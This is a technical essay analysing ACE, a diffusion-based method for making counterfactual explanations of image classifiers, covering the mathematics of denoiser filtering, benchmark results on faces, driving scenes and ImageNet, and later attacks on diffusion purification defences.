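In this example, PGD moves the picture by 0.196 in each direction, half of what ACE's 50 steps allow on the diffusion model's scale. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with weights of 1 along the manifold and 100 across it. Without the filter, the change along the manifold adds 0.196 to the score and the change across it adds 19.6. With the filter, they add about 0.18 and 0.017, so the change along the manifold accounts for most of the effect.

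With weights of 1 and 10,000, though, the remaining change across the manifold contributes about 1.7, which is again the larger contribution. The denoiser suppresses changes across the manifold but doesn't eliminate them, so a sensitive enough classifier will still respond to them. At this noise level, the two contributions are equal when the second weight is about 1,040 times the first.

The filter can also hide something the classifier uses. If the second weight in this example is 500, the faint second coordinate causes 96% of the variance in the score on real data, since it typically moves the score by $500 \times 0.01 = 5$ and the first coordinate moves it by 1. Yet in the filtered attack, the change along the manifold contributes 0.18 and the change across it only 0.08, so someone who looked at the counterfactual would conclude that the classifier mainly uses the first coordinate.

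The example so far is unrealistic because its manifold lines up with one coordinate. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves the second coordinate in full-sized steps even after the filter has made the gradient there tiny. The unfiltered pre-explanation would still contain the whole 0.196. In photographs, the manifold does not line up with individual pixels. Suppose the two numbers are neighbouring pixels that nearly always have similar values. Their common brightness varies a lot and their difference hardly at all, so the manifold runs diagonally. If the weights are still 1 along the manifold and 100 across it, the gradient without the filter is about 71 at one pixel and −70 at the other. PGD then brightens the first and darkens the second, which over a whole picture looks like fine noise. With the filter, the gradient is about 0.69 and 0.57, so PGD brightens both pixels.

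This is the simplest case in which the denoiser turns noise into a change like those in real pictures. It works because the change along the manifold now determines the sign at each pixel. With a weight of 10,000, the signs differ again and PGD goes back to producing noise, even through the filter.

A change can also be consistent with real data and still be hard to see. In the model with 10,000 weak features described at the beginning, an ideal denoiser would leave the attack in place, because moving every weak feature by 0.06 gives exactly the values found in real data from the other class. Bender and colleagues point out that, for images, sending the gradient through the denoiser suppresses the part that does not align with the data manifold, but a classifier may also respond erratically to changes along the manifold.

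### How much noise is enough?

The same formula describes how the two-number picture changes at illustrative noise levels of 0.17 for driving scenes, 0.34 for CelebA, 0.72 for ImageNet and 1.23 for DiME.

| Noise ($\sigma$) | Kept along the manifold | Kept across the manifold | Weight ratio at which both contribute equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 97% | 0.34% | 280 |
| 0.34 | 90% | 0.086% | 1,040 |
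| 0.72 | 66% | 0.019% | 3,400 |
| 1.23 | 40% | 0.0066% | 6,000 |

Too little noise leaves more of the perturbation in place. At a noise level of 0.02, the denoiser would keep 20% of a change across the manifold. More noise helps, but with diminishing returns, because the last column can never exceed 10,000, the ratio between the two variances of the data. For the classifier with weights of 1 and 10,000, then, no amount of noise in a single pass would make the change along the manifold dominate.

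More noise also destroys more of the picture. At a noise level of 1.23, the denoiser keeps only 40% of a picture's difference from the average along the manifold, and it may return a picture of another class. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data in two clusters centred at 1 and −1, where a point from one cluster receives so much noise that denoising takes it to the other. If the clusters are narrow and equally common, the chance that noise carries a point past the midpoint is about 0.2% at a noise level of 0.34, 8% at 0.72 and 21% at 1.23. Jeanneret and colleagues chose $\tau$ to avoid such changes of class.

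Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, proved general versions of both halves of this trade-off. As noise accumulates, the statistical distance between the distributions of clean and attacked pictures never grows. But the error in reconstructing the clean picture is at least the error of the best possible denoiser minus the size of the perturbation. That lower bound rises with the noise, so better training can't remove the problem.

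Zollicoffer and colleagues recommend repeating a weak filter instead of applying a strong one once. The two-number picture shows why this might work. Two passes at a noise level of 0.17 keep more of a change along the manifold (94%) and less of a change across it (0.0012%) than one pass at 0.34. With two passes, the filtered attack on the classifier with weights of 1 and 10,000 would change the score by about 0.19 along the manifold and 0.02 across it. ACE applies its filter once per iteration. Each extra pass would lengthen the chain the gradient has to travel through and redraw some of the image's details at random.

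### Does the filter work by removing high frequencies?

Jeanneret and colleagues explain the filter differently. They want it to remove the high-frequency information that ordinary attacks produce and to output images that look like the training images. High-frequency patterns alternate over a few pixels, as grain does, while low-frequency patterns change gradually, as shading does. They argue that diffusion models meet the first requirement because each denoising step removes high-frequency signals.

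This is partly true. Attacks on ordinary classifiers do produce high-frequency noise, as Augustin and colleagues observed. Natural photographs vary much less at high frequencies than at low ones, so this noise is mostly a change across the manifold. If image statistics were Gaussian and the same everywhere in the image, the ideal denoiser would multiply each frequency by $S/(S+\sigma^2)$, where $S$ is the variance of real images at that frequency. This is the formula from the two-number picture, with frequencies in place of coordinates, and it would remove mainly high frequencies.

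Frequency is a useful rough description of what the denoiser removes, but a filter with a fixed cut-off would model the denoiser poorly because such a filter treats every picture alike. The covariance in the denoiser's derivative depends on the picture. Fur and hair, for example, are full of high frequencies. Where the noisy picture shows fur, the possible clean pictures contain fine strands in various arrangements, so the denoiser allows changes there that it would suppress on a smooth cheek. Graikos and colleagues cite earlier work that found the main directions of a denoiser's response to be wave-like patterns adapted to the data.

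A more serious objection concerns low frequencies. A smooth pattern fits within PGD's limit on each colour value just as well as grain does. For example, a person would barely notice if a whole CelebA picture were brightened by 8/255. On the diffusion model's scale, this raises all 49,152 colour values by about 0.063. The filter's noise, averaged over that many values, has a standard deviation of only $0.34/\sqrt{49{,}152} \approx 0.0015$. The brightening is about 40 times as large, so the denoiser can still detect it. Since real photographs differ greatly in overall brightness, the denoiser should leave it in place.

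The frequencies in ordinary attacks are weak evidence about ACE. An ordinary attack can use high frequencies freely if the classifier responds to them. ACE computes its gradient through the filter, so it tends to produce changes that pass through it, including faint low-frequency patterns if the classifier responds to those. Removing high frequencies would therefore produce visible changes only if the classifier's sensitivity to invisible changes were limited to high frequencies.

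Replacing the diffusion model with a simple blur would help separate the two explanations. If removing high frequencies is enough, attacks through the blur should also produce meaningful changes. The ablations in the ACE paper compare several attacks and versions of the refinement stage, but don't include this test.

### Searching in a generative model's own coordinates

The idea of using a generative model to reshape the gradient is not specific to denoising. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, developed a theory of it for normalizing flows. A normalizing flow is an invertible network $g$ that turns a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into a picture $x = g(z)$. Training makes the codes of real pictures follow a simple Gaussian distribution. Because the network is invertible, every picture has exactly one code and the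 conversion loses no information. (Mathematicians call a smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse a diffeomorphism, hence the title.)

Their method finds the code of the original picture, changes the code along the gradient of the classifier's confidence $f_t$ in the target class, and converts the result back. For a small step size $\lambda$, the picture then moves by

$$\Delta x \approx \lambda\, A A^\top \nabla_x f_t(x), \qquad A = \frac{\partial g}{\partial z}.$$

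As in ACE, a matrix from the generative model multiplies the ordinary pixel gradient. In the two-number example, a perfect flow multiplies the first coordinate of the code by 1 and the second by 0.01, so $AA^\top$ multiplies the gradient by 1 along the manifold and by 0.0001 across it. As the noise increases, the denoiser approaches this same 10,000 to 1 ratio.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a well-trained flow, the factors across the manifold go to zero as the layer of data around the manifold becomes infinitely thin. They proved a similar result for autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two other types of generative model, under the stronger assumption that the model can generate all of the data. Both results concern a limit, so when the layer has some thickness, as in the example, the factor is small but not zero.

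They tested the idea on data along a helix in three-dimensional space, where the distance to the manifold can be calculated exactly. One class occupied the upper half of the helix and the other the lower half. In 1,000 successful searches, ordinary gradient steps ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, and steps in the flow's coordinates ended at 0.01. Both searches reached the same target confidence, so the difference could not be detected from the classifier's output.

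No one can calculate the manifold of photographs in this way, so for celebrity faces Dombrowski and colleagues compared distances to training images instead. Measured in pixels, adversarial examples were no farther from the training images than originals or counterfactuals were, but they were farther away in the flow's coordinates. This fits the idea that attacks leave the manifold. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the flow defines the coordinates and stretches the directions in which it has learned that data vary little. In the example, a move of 0.196 perpendicular to the manifold becomes a distance of 19.6 in the flow's coordinates.

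*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) also objects that a search using straight-line distance between codes cannot guarantee a path along the data manifold, because standard decoders do not preserve the data's topology. For example, two separate groups of pictures may have neighbouring codes, with unrealistic pictures in between. The paper proposes measuring distance by how the decoder stretches the space and where it is uncertain.

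Flows also need a lot of memory, because every layer has to be as large as the picture. A diffusion model avoids this requirement, but ACE lacks the flow's exact correspondence between codes and pictures. Unlike ACE's attack, the flow method returns a picture that the generator itself produced.

### Where real denoisers depart from the ideal

A denoiser that was ideal for its training set would make a poor filter because it would replace a new face with a similar one from that set. It would treat the training images as the only possible clean pictures, and at low noise its weighted average of them would be practically the one nearest to the input, an effect that *Physics Matters in PnP* calls memorization. A useful network has to estimate how faces vary in general from a limited number of examples, and errors in that estimate also affect its derivative.

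One such error, noted by Graikos and colleagues, is that a trained denoiser's derivative $J$ is not perfectly symmetric, whereas a covariance matrix always is. The filter multiplies a change to the picture by $J$, while the attack multiplies the gradient by $J^\top$. When the two matrices differ, the attack may choose a direction in which real images don't vary, even if the filter's outputs look realistic.

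Graikos and colleagues also found indirect evidence that trained denoisers respond to directions in which data do not vary. They trained a small image generator on ImageNet with an extra penalty for responding to random changes in its input. The penalty left its strongest responses unchanged but lowered its FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, from 59.8 to 56.1. They attribute this improvement to weaker responses in directions unrelated to the data. The generator worked on compressed representations of images, so the result may not carry over to ACE's models, which work on pixels.

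Yuezhang and Wei (2025) made more direct measurements in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. They passed slightly different versions of CIFAR-10 pictures through a diffusion filter, using the same noise for each, and measured how much of the difference remained. For a random change, 55% survived at step 10 of the noise process, 30% at step 50, 23% at step 100 (which corresponds roughly to the CelebA illustration), and 20% at step 150. As in the two-number picture, the suppression is strong but has diminishing returns.

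The denoiser nevertheless suppresses random changes less than the simple picture predicts. Yuezhang and Wei cite an estimate that images in CIFAR-100, a similar collection, vary in about 30 independent ways, out of 3,072 colour values. If a denoiser kept 90% of a change in those 30 directions and nothing in the others, a random change would retain about 9% of its length. The measured 23% suggests that there is no sharp division between directions on and off the manifold, that the trained denoiser lets through changes it should remove, or probably both. Yuezhang and Wei also tracked a random change through the denoising steps. It shrank quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected if the part off the manifold disappeared first, but the rates differed systematically from those for Gaussian data. Because they define directions as on or off the manifold by the diffusion model's own response,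 these results aren't independent evidence that what survives looks meaningful to a person.

How much of a change survives also depends on whether the sampler adds fresh noise between steps. For the two-number picture, a sampler that adds none would keep about 3% of a change across the manifold instead of 0.09%. It has to squeeze the whole spread of noisy pictures into the narrow spread of real ones while preserving the influence of each starting point. ACE's random steps can erase that influence and supply new variation. In the CIFAR-10 measurements at step 100, the sampler without fresh noise also let more through, 28% against 23%, but the gap was far smaller than in the example.

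The filter also doesn't restore the original picture. The attacked CIFAR-10 pictures were an average distance of 1.08 from their clean versions before filtering and 3.64 after. Most of the distance after filtering comes from the filter's random noise, which produces different details on every run. The attacked and clean pictures end up close to each other only when both are filtered with the same noise.

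For Gaussian data, the denoiser's derivative is the same whatever the noise, but for real images it depends on the noise draw. Yuezhang and Wei computed attacks through the filter with two different fixed draws, and the resulting perturbations had a correlation of only 0.08. Changes computed by attacking a single draw thus work mostly for that draw. ACE draws fresh noise at every iteration, which should counteract this, although each step still follows the gradient for a single draw.

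## What did the first experiments show?

Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on faces, driving scenes and ImageNet photographs, mostly comparing it with their earlier method, DiME. ACE flipped the classifier's decision on nearly every face and driving scene, and usually changed the pictures less than DiME did. But an ordinary adversarial attack would also do well on most of the measures they used. Their best evidence on hidden perturbations comes from a smaller experiment in which they replaced one version of the denoiser with another.

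### Pictures, classifiers and rival methods

CelebA contains about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The experiments used two of these, smile and age, on both CelebA and CelebA-HQ, a smaller collection of sharper pictures. A DenseNet121, a standard image network, classified the faces. Another DenseNet121 classified street scenes from two related collections, BDD100k and BDD-OIA, by whether a car should drive forward or slow down. For ImageNet, the classifier was an ordinary ResNet-50 and the task was to turn one animal into another within three pairs, such as zebras and sorrel horses.

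The team took the face and driving classifiers from earlier papers, so that ACE explained the same networks as its main rivals. The most important rival besides DiME was STEEX, a 2022 method that edits the codes an image generator uses for separate regions, such as a mouth or a road. The figures for STEEX come from its own paper, but the team ran DiME themselves on the new datasets. With its default settings, DiME flipped the classifier's decision on only 41% of CelebA-HQ pictures. Giving the classifier's loss more weight raised this to 97%.

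### What the measures measure

The flip rate is the share of attempted counterfactuals that the classifier under study puts in the target class.

Realism is harder to score. The usual measure is FID, which compares two sets of pictures by their statistics. A separate network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features, and one computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features for each set:

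$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, this reduces to $(m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$, where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation, so a low value means the sets are alike. Here one set holds the originals and the other the successful counterfactuals made from them. A method that returned every picture unchanged would get a perfect score of zero. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes this as a strong bias towards methods that barely alter the pixels.

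Jeanneret and colleagues noticed the bias and introduced split FID. They divide the pictures into two halves, make counterfactuals from one half, compare them with the originals in the other, and average the score over ten such splits. This way, no counterfactual is compared with its own original. Unchanged pictures no longer score zero, because two sets of different faces always differ a little.

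Face similarity measures how close the counterfactual is to the original. A face-recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Two random CelebA-HQ faces score about 0.26, and identical pictures score 1. An older measure only counted how many pairs passed as the same person at a threshold of 0.5, and nearly all methods did well on it.

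The last group of measures asks whether a counterfactual changed more than it should have. A network trained to recognise all 40 CelebA attributes looks at both pictures, and one counts how many of its answers change. The count includes the target attribute, so a clean change from serious to smiling should score 1. Fewer is supposed to be better, but in the DiME paper the team had already objected that attributes are correlated in real faces. A method that correctly revealed a classifier's reliance on several of them would score worse than one that changed only the mouth. They proposed the correlation difference instead:

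$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_a \big|c_{qa} - c^{M}_{qa}\big|,$$

where $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and another attribute $a$ in the dataset's labels, and $c^{M}_{qa}$ is the correlation between the changes that the method makes to the two. A low value means that attributes change together about as much as they occur together.

### Results on faces

Lower is better in every column except face similarity.

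| Task | Method | FID | Split FID | Face similarity | Attributes changed | Correlation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | DiME | 3.17 | 4.89 | 0.73 | 3.72 | 2.30 |
| | ACE, $\ell_1$ | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.87 | 2.94 | 1.73 |
| | ACE, $\ell_2$ | 1.90 | 4.56 | 0.87 | 2.77 | 1.56 |
| CelebA, age | DiME | 4.15 | 5.89 | 0.67 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| | ACE, $\ell_1$ | 1.45 | 4.12 | 0.78 | 3.20 | 2.94 |
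| | ACE, $\ell_2$ | 2.08 | 4.62 | 0.80 | 2.94 | 2.82 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.82 |
| | ACE, $\ell_1$ | 3.21 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.61 |
| | ACE, $\ell_2$ | 6.93 | 22.0 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 2.21 |
| CelebA-HQ, age | DiME | 18.7 | 27.8 | 0.66 | 2.10 | 4.29 |
| | ACE, $\ell_1$ | 5.31 | 21.7 | 0.81 | 1.53 | 5.40 |
| | ACE, $\ell_2$ | 16.4 | 28.2 | 0.77 | 1.92 | 4.21 |

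STEEX was well behind both, with an FID of 10.2 for smiles on CelebA and 21.9 on CelebA-HQ. On ordinary CelebA, Jeanneret and colleagues write that ACE beats DiME on all measures with either distance. Their table has one small exception in the age task, where the $\ell_1$ version scores 3.20 for the number of attributes changed and DiME scores 3.13.

The results are more mixed on CelebA-HQ. DiME has a lower correlation difference than ACE for smiles, and for age it does better than the $\ell_1$ version of ACE but not the $\ell_2$ version. DiME also does better on COUT, a score that copies the changed pixels into the original bit by bit and tracks how soon the classifier's confidence moves to the target class. For age, the realism ranking depends on the measure, since the $\ell_2$ version of ACE has a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse split FID (28.2 against 27.8).

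ACE also produced less varied explanations than DiME. The team measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between repeated counterfactuals for the same face, and ACE scored 0.110 while DiME scored 0.213. They switched off ACE's mask for this test because DiME has no mask. Varying the number of denoising steps in refinement raised ACE's score to 0.144.

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), Weng, Pegios and colleagues timed ACE and DiME on 1,000 CelebA faces, using the same graphics card. ACE took about 2 hours 18 minutes and DiME about 12 hours 10 minutes, but ACE used eight times as much memory.

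### Driving scenes and ImageNet

ACE changed the classifier's decision on at least 99.9% of the driving scenes, compared with about 91% for DiME. FID on BDD100k was 1.02 for the $\ell_1$ version of ACE, 7.94 for DiME and 58.8 for STEEX. To change the decision, ACE put traffic-light colours on buildings, in patches so small that Jeanneret and colleagues enlarged them for the reader. The results are hardly typical street scenes, even though FID was close to zero. A red patch on a wall may still be a good explanation, since it suggests that the classifier reacts to spots that look like red lights wherever they are.

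ImageNet was much harder.

| Pair | Flip rate, $\ell_1$ | Flip rate, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 47% | 81% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 77% | 95% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 85% | 97% |

The paper's general claim that all its methods succeed at least 95% of the time therefore can't include ImageNet. The rates are all whole percentages, which would fit about 100 pictures per pair. With so few pictures, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, but the gap between the two distances for zebras is too large to be chance. The gap makes sense if turning a zebra into a horse requires changes over the whole animal, because the $\ell_1$ penalty favours changes in a few places.

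The paper's most persuasive pictures include its successful ImageNet examples, in which horses gained stripes, cougars gained spots and Egyptian cats gained fluffy fur. Some zebras turned brown and gained a stable-like background, which suggests that the classifier uses the setting as well as the animal. These examples were selected, but they show that an attack through the filter can produce changes a person recognises, even though the classifier had no adversarial training.

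### Why good scores do not rule out an adversarial perturbation

An ordinary PGD attack entered in this comparison would flip the classifier's decision on almost every picture, because that is what it optimises. The pictures would look the same as the originals, so their FID would probably be close to zero and their face similarity close to 1. If the perturbation fooled only the classifier under study, the attribute network would detect no change and the count of changed attributes would be 0, which is better than the score for an edit that changed only the smile. Split FID would not penalise the attack much either, since faces with an invisible perturbation would be about as far from the other half of the dataset as untouched faces are.

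Another weakness of the flip rate is that it is measured with the same classifier that was attacked. A visible smile and a hidden pattern count equally if both move that classifier's output across the decision boundary.

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) compared a plain gradient search, which makes tiny changes, with a generative method that makes larger and more natural ones. On handwritten digits the gradient search got the better FID, 25 against 38, although people would find it harder to recognise the target digit in its pictures. On CelebA-HQ faces the gradient search changed the classifier's prediction for 96% of the images but got the worse FID, 206 against 98. So FID sometimes does expose adversarial changes. However, the paper computed FID with features from a network identical to the one being explained instead of from Inception,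 and an attack on a classifier may disturb that network's features more than Inception's.

Comparing methods at a single setting is also a problem, because any method can lower its FID by editing less. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains detectors of faked images, points out that the best FID in this use is an intermediate value, since a value near zero means that the method made no edit and a very high one means that it destroyed the picture. The paper therefore varies the editing strength of each method, including ACE, and compares the resulting curves. ACE's low FID in the 2023 tables may partly reflect its mask, which restores the original pixels over much of the picture.

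These scores don't establish whether ACE's changes are adversarial. That requires other evidence, such as the prediction of a second classifier, which Bender and colleagues include in their evaluation.

### What happened when the denoiser changed

The most informative experiment in the ACE paper was meant to justify the refinement stage. Jeanneret and colleagues ran the classifier on four versions of the CelebA pre-explanations: unchanged, after the shortened denoising used in the attack, after denoising with all the diffusion model's steps, and after the complete refinement with its mask. The scores match the $\ell_1$ version of ACE for smiles and the $\ell_2$ version for age.

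| Picture shown to the classifier | Flip rate, smile | Flip rate, age | FID, smile | Split FID, smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-explanation, unfiltered | 99.82% | 99.55% | 1.87 | 4.63 |
| After shortened denoising | 99.97% | 99.77% | 8.31 | 10.30 |
| After denoising with all steps | 93.37% | 93.50% | 2.64 | 4.61 |
| Finished counterfactual | 99.86% | 99.35% | 1.27 | 3.97 |

On the smile task, the shortened denoising undid about 3 in 10,000 flips in the classifier's decision, and the full denoising undid about 660 in 10,000. Both use the same trained network but take different numbers of steps. If the difference arose because the attack was tuned to the shortened version, as Jeanneret and colleagues believe, roughly one flip in fifteen worked only with that version. One would expect this from a hidden perturbation, since a real smile should still be a smile after a slightly different denoising.

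The drop could have other causes. Some counterfactuals may have only just crossed the boundary. Weng and colleagues found that the classifier's confidence in the target class averaged about 0.80 for ACE's $\ell_1$ smiles and 0.91 for DiME's, so many cases are probably borderline. Random variation around the boundary can't be the whole explanation, though, because the shortened denoising also draws fresh noise, and almost nothing flipped back with it. The full version would have to push pictures towards their old class more systematically. It might do that simply because it is a better denoiser. If it makes an unusual half-smile look more like a typical serious face, it weakens a change that a person could see. The full version may also have added slightly more noise, depending on its starting step, which the paper does not give.

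The ablation has no control for how often the full denoising changes the class of a picture that nobody has attacked. If that happened to a few per cent of faces, part of the drop would have nothing to do with the attack. It would also help to look at the pictures that flipped back. If most of them had a visible smile, the hidden-perturbation reading would be wrong for those cases.

The 93% survival rate is encouraging but not decisive. Since the two filters share a network, a perturbation that exploits an error in what the network has learned could pass through both. Smooth, faint patterns that a good denoiser should keep would also pass. The paper does not include a harder test, which would be to denoise the pre-explanations with a diffusion model trained separately on other faces.

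The table also illustrates FID's bias. Pre-explanations contain visible artefacts, according to the team, yet their FID for smiles is lower than that of the fully denoised pictures. The two have practically equal split FID.

Denoising also reduced the correlation difference for smiles, from 3.05 in the pre-explanations to 1.68 after the shortened denoising, while the number of changed attributes stayed almost the same. Jeanneret and colleagues take this as a sign that the diffusion model has learned how facial attributes depend on one another. They may be right, but this makes the explanation harder to interpret. If the attack changes a mouth and the denoiser adds the raised cheeks that normally go with a smile, a viewer can't tell whether the classifier relies on the cheeks.

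### Checks with real photographs

Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of their CelebA-HQ counterfactuals from young to old involved a frown. To test this, they photographed one person before and after frowning, with the same scenery, and the classification changed from young to old. The smile counterfactuals suggested that the classifier responds to high cheekbones and red cheeks. It classified a person with high cheekbones as smiling when the person was not, and red make-up on the cheeks increased the classifier's confidence.

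These photographs have an advantage over every score in the paper because no attack or diffusion model altered them, so a hidden perturbation cannot have caused the result. They show that the classifier can make these mistakes on real faces.

They show little beyond that. The paper illustrates each idea with a single case and does not report how many people or ideas the team tried. A frown also changes the eyes, the forehead and the shadows, and without photographs of other expressions it's hard to say which of these mattered. Someone could have guessed the cheekbone result without a counterfactual, since smiling raises the cheeks and "high cheekbones" is one of CelebA's labels. Measuring how reliable ACE's hints are would require listing them in advance, testing each on many people, and comparing the success rate with that of guesses made without ACE. Even a confirmed hint about frowns would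 not show whether the frown or something less visible had flipped the decision in any given counterfactual.

### Lower flip rates in later reruns

Later teams that compared ACE with their own methods did not always get such high flip rates from it. Weng and colleagues used the same CelebA classifier and diffusion model as the original. With the $\ell_1$ version, they got 97.6% on smiles and 96.2% on age, close to the published results. With the $\ell_2$ version, they got 84.3% on smiles and 77.5% on age. The age figure is well below the 99.35% in the ACE paper's ablation for what appears to be the same version and task.

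The gap is larger on CelebA-HQ. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared ACE with CECAS, their own variant of it. ACE flipped the classifier's decision on 77.5% of the pictures for smiles, 63.5% for age and 26.8% for gender. The 2023 paper did not test gender and gives no separate flip rates for CelebA-HQ, only a general minimum of 95%, so the shortfall is at least 17 points for smiles and 31 for age.

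The problem with the rerun seems to be specific to CelebA-HQ. Qiao and colleagues got flip rates of 99.05% on ordinary CelebA smiles and 99.9% on BDD-OIA, both in line with the original. They probably used fewer pictures, since their split FID for ACE on CelebA smiles is 26.4, compared with 4.0 in the original, and FID tends to rise as the sample shrinks. But a smaller sample makes a flip rate less precise without pushing it down.

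The refinement stage is one possible cause because, as Weng and colleagues point out, it can return a picture to its old class. This hardly ever happened on ordinary CelebA, where refinement lowered the flip rate by less than half a point in the ablation. The stronger noise used for CelebA-HQ would make refinement more likely to undo a flip, but that can't explain why the original team did not see the same drop.

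Different settings are perhaps a more likely explanation. The rerun's table of settings lists 500 diffusion steps for CelebA-HQ, the length of the full chain, but not the number of steps kept. If the attack and the refinement used different numbers, the flip rate would fall, as it did by about six points in the ablation. The choice between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ matters too, and Qiao and colleagues report a single ACE result for each task without naming the distance. Researchers also often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and this can matter a lot, since changing one setting raised DiME from 41% to 97% on the same dataset.

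Qiao and colleagues also criticise some of ACE's pictures. When ACE made young women look old, it sometimes put dark patches on their chins. They consider the patches an artefact of the link between beards and age among the men in the data. If the classifier uses a dark chin as evidence of age, however, the patches accurately show a flaw in the classifier, and a method that suppressed them would hide it. Weng and colleagues show the opposite kind of failure, in a face that ACE was supposed to make smile. The result looks natural but has no noticeable smile.

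## Does a diffusion denoiser remove adversarial perturbations?

A year before ACE, security researchers used the same kind of filter as a defence, called diffusion purification. They add noise to an incoming image and denoise it before classifying it, hoping to remove any adversarial perturbation. Several teams have since attacked this defence, and their results are the most direct evidence of how much adversarial content such a filter lets through.

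### The original claim

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the defence under the name DiffPure. They expected added noise to wash out adversarial perturbations, which they regarded as small local structures, and supported this with a theorem. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean pictures after adding noise up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the same for attacked pictures. Then

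$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, g(t)^2 \int p_t(x)\, \big\|\nabla \log p_t(x) - \nabla \log q_t(x)\big\|^2 dx \;\le\; 0,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and $g(t)$ sets how fast noise enters. More noise therefore always brings the two distributions closer together. Once they are close enough, a denoiser that recovers clean pictures from noisy ones should do so for attacked pictures too.

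The theorem doesn't specify how close they get at a given noise level, but this is easy to calculate for a single picture. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses the first tenth of the noise process, the same fraction that ACE uses for CelebA faces, so the noise is again about 0.34 relative to the picture. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 has a length of about 3.5 on the diffusion model's scale. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked pictures therefore form two clouds whose centres are about ten standard deviations apart. A person can't see the perturbation under the noise, but plenty of information about it remains, and whether it is removed depends on the denoiser.

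Nie and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the distance between the purified picture and the clean one. This limit equals the size of the perturbation plus terms that grow with the noise, so it never guarantees that purification brings the picture closer to the clean one.

### Attacks computed with and without the filter

An attacker who doesn't know about the filter computes a perturbation on the classifier alone. An attacker who does know can compute it through the filter, as ACE does. Nie and colleagues tested both cases with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and these were the accuracies of the filtered classifier:

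| Pictures and limit on the perturbation | No attack | Attack computed without the filter | Attack computed through the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 89.0% | 89.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 91.0% | 90.4% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 67.8% | 67.0% | 40.9% |

Without the filter, the attacks in the third column reduced accuracy to zero on all three tests. With it, they had almost no effect. The attacks were tested on only 512 pictures, so differences of half a point are not meaningful. A diffusion filter is therefore very good at removing perturbations that were not designed to survive it. This also suggests that attacking first and denoising afterwards, which takes less computation than ACE, would return most pictures to their original class.

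ACE's changes correspond to the last column, where the filter did much worse even in this first evaluation.

The team also tested smile classification on CelebA-HQ, one of ACE's tasks. The filter ran half of the full noising process, compared with a fifth in ACE's setting for the same dataset, and the attacker could change each colour value by 16/255. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 59.1%. In the same test for an eyeglasses classifier, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.6%. So the protection depends heavily on the attribute, and smiles seem to be a hard case.

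The attack in that test approximated the filter's gradient by treating the filter as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers a reason why this works badly for diffusion filters. They make structured changes even to clean pictures, whereas simple filters such as blurring and JPEG compression leave a picture nearly unchanged. The true accuracy on smiles under attack was therefore probably below 59.1%.

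### Better gradients, lower robustness

To save memory, Nie and colleagues reconstructed the gradient by numerically solving a second equation instead of backpropagating through the denoising chain. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that numerical errors were weakening the attack, so they backpropagated through a chain with fewer denoising steps. Under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with the older gradients and 46.8% with the new ones. DiffPure was the same in both tests, so nearly 28 percentage points of its apparent protection came from poor gradients. The accuracy of GDMP, a similar defence that also guides the denoising, fell from 75.6% to 24.1% when Lee and Kim replaced the approximate gradients used in its earlier evaluation.

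*ADBM* (2024) also found the earlier tests insufficient and measured 45.8% accuracy for DiffPure under attack. The perturbations were limited to 8/255, so they were hard to see. Perturbations this small, when computed through the denoiser, thus defeat it on roughly half of the pictures it would otherwise handle correctly.

In ACE's own ablation, the attack used a shortened diffusion chain, and about 93% of the flips survived denoising with all the model's steps. Surviving the longer denoising is not good evidence that a change is meaningful, because Lee and Kim also computed their adversarial perturbations through a shortened chain, and many of them worked against the full one.

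Two later papers argue that even these accuracies are overestimates. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that a random filter should be tested more than once per picture, because an attacker whose picture fails can submit it again. It also argues that averaging gradients over all noise draws weakens an attack. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient code and counted an attack as successful if any of several filtered copies fooled the classifier. With both changes, accuracy fell below 17.19%.

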